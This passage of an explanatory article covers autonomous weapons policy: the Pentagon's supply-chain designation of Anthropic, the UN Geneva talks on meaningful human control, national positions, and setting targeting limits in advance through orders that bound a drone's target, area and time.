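- On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. That law covers "any person" able to deny or disrupt the use of a system, so Anthropic's motives did not matter.

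After the September ruling, the Pentagon could continue to remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. Other agencies could still use it. Anthropic said it was considering further review, according to the Associated Press's *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

The June memorandum also directs agencies to make sure that no company can disable or change an AI system the forces depend on. Suppliers may therefore have to rely on the government's rules. The Lieber Institute article reports that OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon refers to existing policy on human control. If the agreement doesn't specify a version of that policy, a revised directive could loosen the company's limits without anyone renegotiating the contract.

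### The Geneva talks

The international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its member countries decide by consensus, so a few can block what the rest want.

Many governments want a binding rule based on *meaningful human control*, a phrase that the British campaign group Article 36 introduced in 2013. The phrase has no agreed definition, but it usually means that a person understands how the weapon behaves, knows enough about the place where it will operate, and can limit or stop it. At a meeting of the convention's expert group in March 2026, more than 70 states supported a binding standard of this kind. The American delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead.

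In September, the experts agreed on elements of a possible instrument but left open whether it would be binding, according to the Turkish news site Anews. In October, 163 states in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, backed a resolution calling for negotiations. The convention's review conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The experts will develop an instrument in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend what legal form it should take.

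Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted one by the end of 2026. The Anews report on the outcome also quotes the International Committee of the Red Cross as regretting a missed opportunity.

### Why governments disagree

The United States argues that the laws of war already require human judgement about whether a target is military, whether the harm to civilians would be excessive and what precautions to take. It says that what counts as appropriate judgement depends on the weapon and the place, so a defence against drones may need less human input than an attack drone in a city. It also argues that a fixed standard would put its forces at a disadvantage against opponents without one.

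Russia also reportedly opposed an immediate mandate to negotiate a treaty. It explained why in a 2019 working paper for the expert group, arguing that existing law is sufficient, that each state should choose its own forms of human control, and that autonomous weapons may make fewer errors than people.

The Red Cross is worried that users can't reliably predict what autonomous weapons will hit, which makes it hard to protect civilians. It wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restrict the rest. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, says that more than 95 states spoke in favour of a treaty at the conference and that further delay puts civilians at risk. The UN human rights office warned that armed groups and criminals could get hold of autonomous weapons that target people.

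The need for speed is a weaker argument against the Red Cross proposal than it sounds. The Lieber Institute article warns that a rigid rule could slow operators down against fast threats by forcing them to control everything manually. But the proposal would still allow a gun like Phalanx, which defends a small area against missiles while a crew supervises. It would restrict the launcher-hunting drone much more, though nobody on the ground has to act within seconds when that drone takes off.

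The American point about opponents is stronger. A treaty can't restrain a country that doesn't join, and inspectors would struggle to tell from a drone's hardware whether its software requires human approval. Supporters could take the negotiations to the General Assembly, where no single state has a veto. Governments negotiated the 1997 landmine ban outside the convention after talks there had produced only restrictions. Most countries joined the ban, but the United States and Russia never did, and five European neighbours of Russia left in 2025 and 2026 because they felt threatened.

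### Deciding beforehand

Pre-delegation is the main legal answer to the claim that there is no time for a person to decide. The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977) places the duty to check targets on those who "plan or decide upon an attack", but doesn't require them to decide at the last second. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it accepts that commanders must take precautions.

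The technique itself is less controversial than the treaty. The Pentagon's directive requires weapons to keep to a timeframe and an area. The expert group's 2023 report, which all participants accepted, proposed limits on types of target, duration, area and scale where necessary. The Red Cross has recommended similar limits since 2021, along with conditions such as the absence of civilians. In the case of the launcher-hunting drone, an officer might sign an order like this:

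| Limit | The order | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Type of target | One model of rocket launcher | The drone attacks a decoy or a similar lorry |
| Area | The 10 km square | A convoy of refugees drives into it |
| Duration | Two hours | The situation changes after ten minutes |
| Conditions | No attack if people are within 100 metres; two attacks at most | People are inside a vehicle or under trees |

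The officer can spend an hour on this order, ask a lawyer and look at new images. If the drone then hits something the order permitted, investigators know who gave the order.

One objection is that circumstances change after launch. The same protocol requires people to cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't a military one, but an officer who has lost contact with the drone can't tell what it is targeting. Defenders reply that nobody can recall an artillery shell either. But a shell lands within a minute or so, roughly where someone aimed it, while the drone may choose its target two hours after launch.

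How serious the objection is depends largely on time and area. Suppose a civilian vehicle that the software would mistake for a launcher enters the square at random, once every 10 hours on average. If arrivals are independent, the chance that at least one enters during the mission is

chance = 1 − e^(−duration ÷ 10 hours)

| Time without human contact | Chance that such a vehicle enters |
|---|---|
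| 15 seconds | 0.04% |
| 10 minutes | 1.7% |
| 2 hours | 18% |
| 24 hours | 91% |

Halving the sides of the square cuts its area to a quarter. If traffic falls in proportion, the two-hour risk drops from 18 to about 5 percent. The objection is weak for the last 15 seconds of a Ukrainian drone's flight, but close to decisive for a drone that searches alone all day.

These figures assume that vehicles arrive by chance. An enemy who has worked out what the drone looks for can send a decoy into a village, and no average can account for that. The officer can reduce the danger by changing the order often and keeping villages out of the square, but can't eliminate it.

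### Command instead of control

Some researchers prefer the term "human command" to "human control". Kate Devitt, an Australian researcher, used the phrase "meaningful human command" in a 2023 paper, and Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues made it the title of their chapter on soldiers and robots. Devitt compares orders like the one above to the documents in which patients record, while well, what treatment they want if they can no longer decide. She proposes an "advance control directive" for weapons that act too fast, or over too long a period, for a person to follow.

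The comparison is useful partly because doctors know the weaknesses of these documents. Patients cannot foresee every illness, so many also name a relative who can decide when the document doesn't fit the situation. The military equivalent would be an officer with the authority to change the order or recall the drone while the communications link lasts.

"Command" also describes what the officer does more accurately than "control". Nobody controls a drone that is out of contact, but an officer has given it a task and limits. Armies already command people this way. A captain tells a sergeant what to achieve and lets the sergeant decide how.

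But the captain can do this because the sergeant understands the purpose of the order and answers for carrying it out. A sergeant sent to destroy a launcher who finds children playing around it will stop, even if the captain never mentioned children. The drone will stop only if somebody thought to include children in its conditions and its camera recognises them. Calling the arrangement "command" could make it seem safer than it is and lead officers to give the drone orders as short as the ones they give the sergeant.
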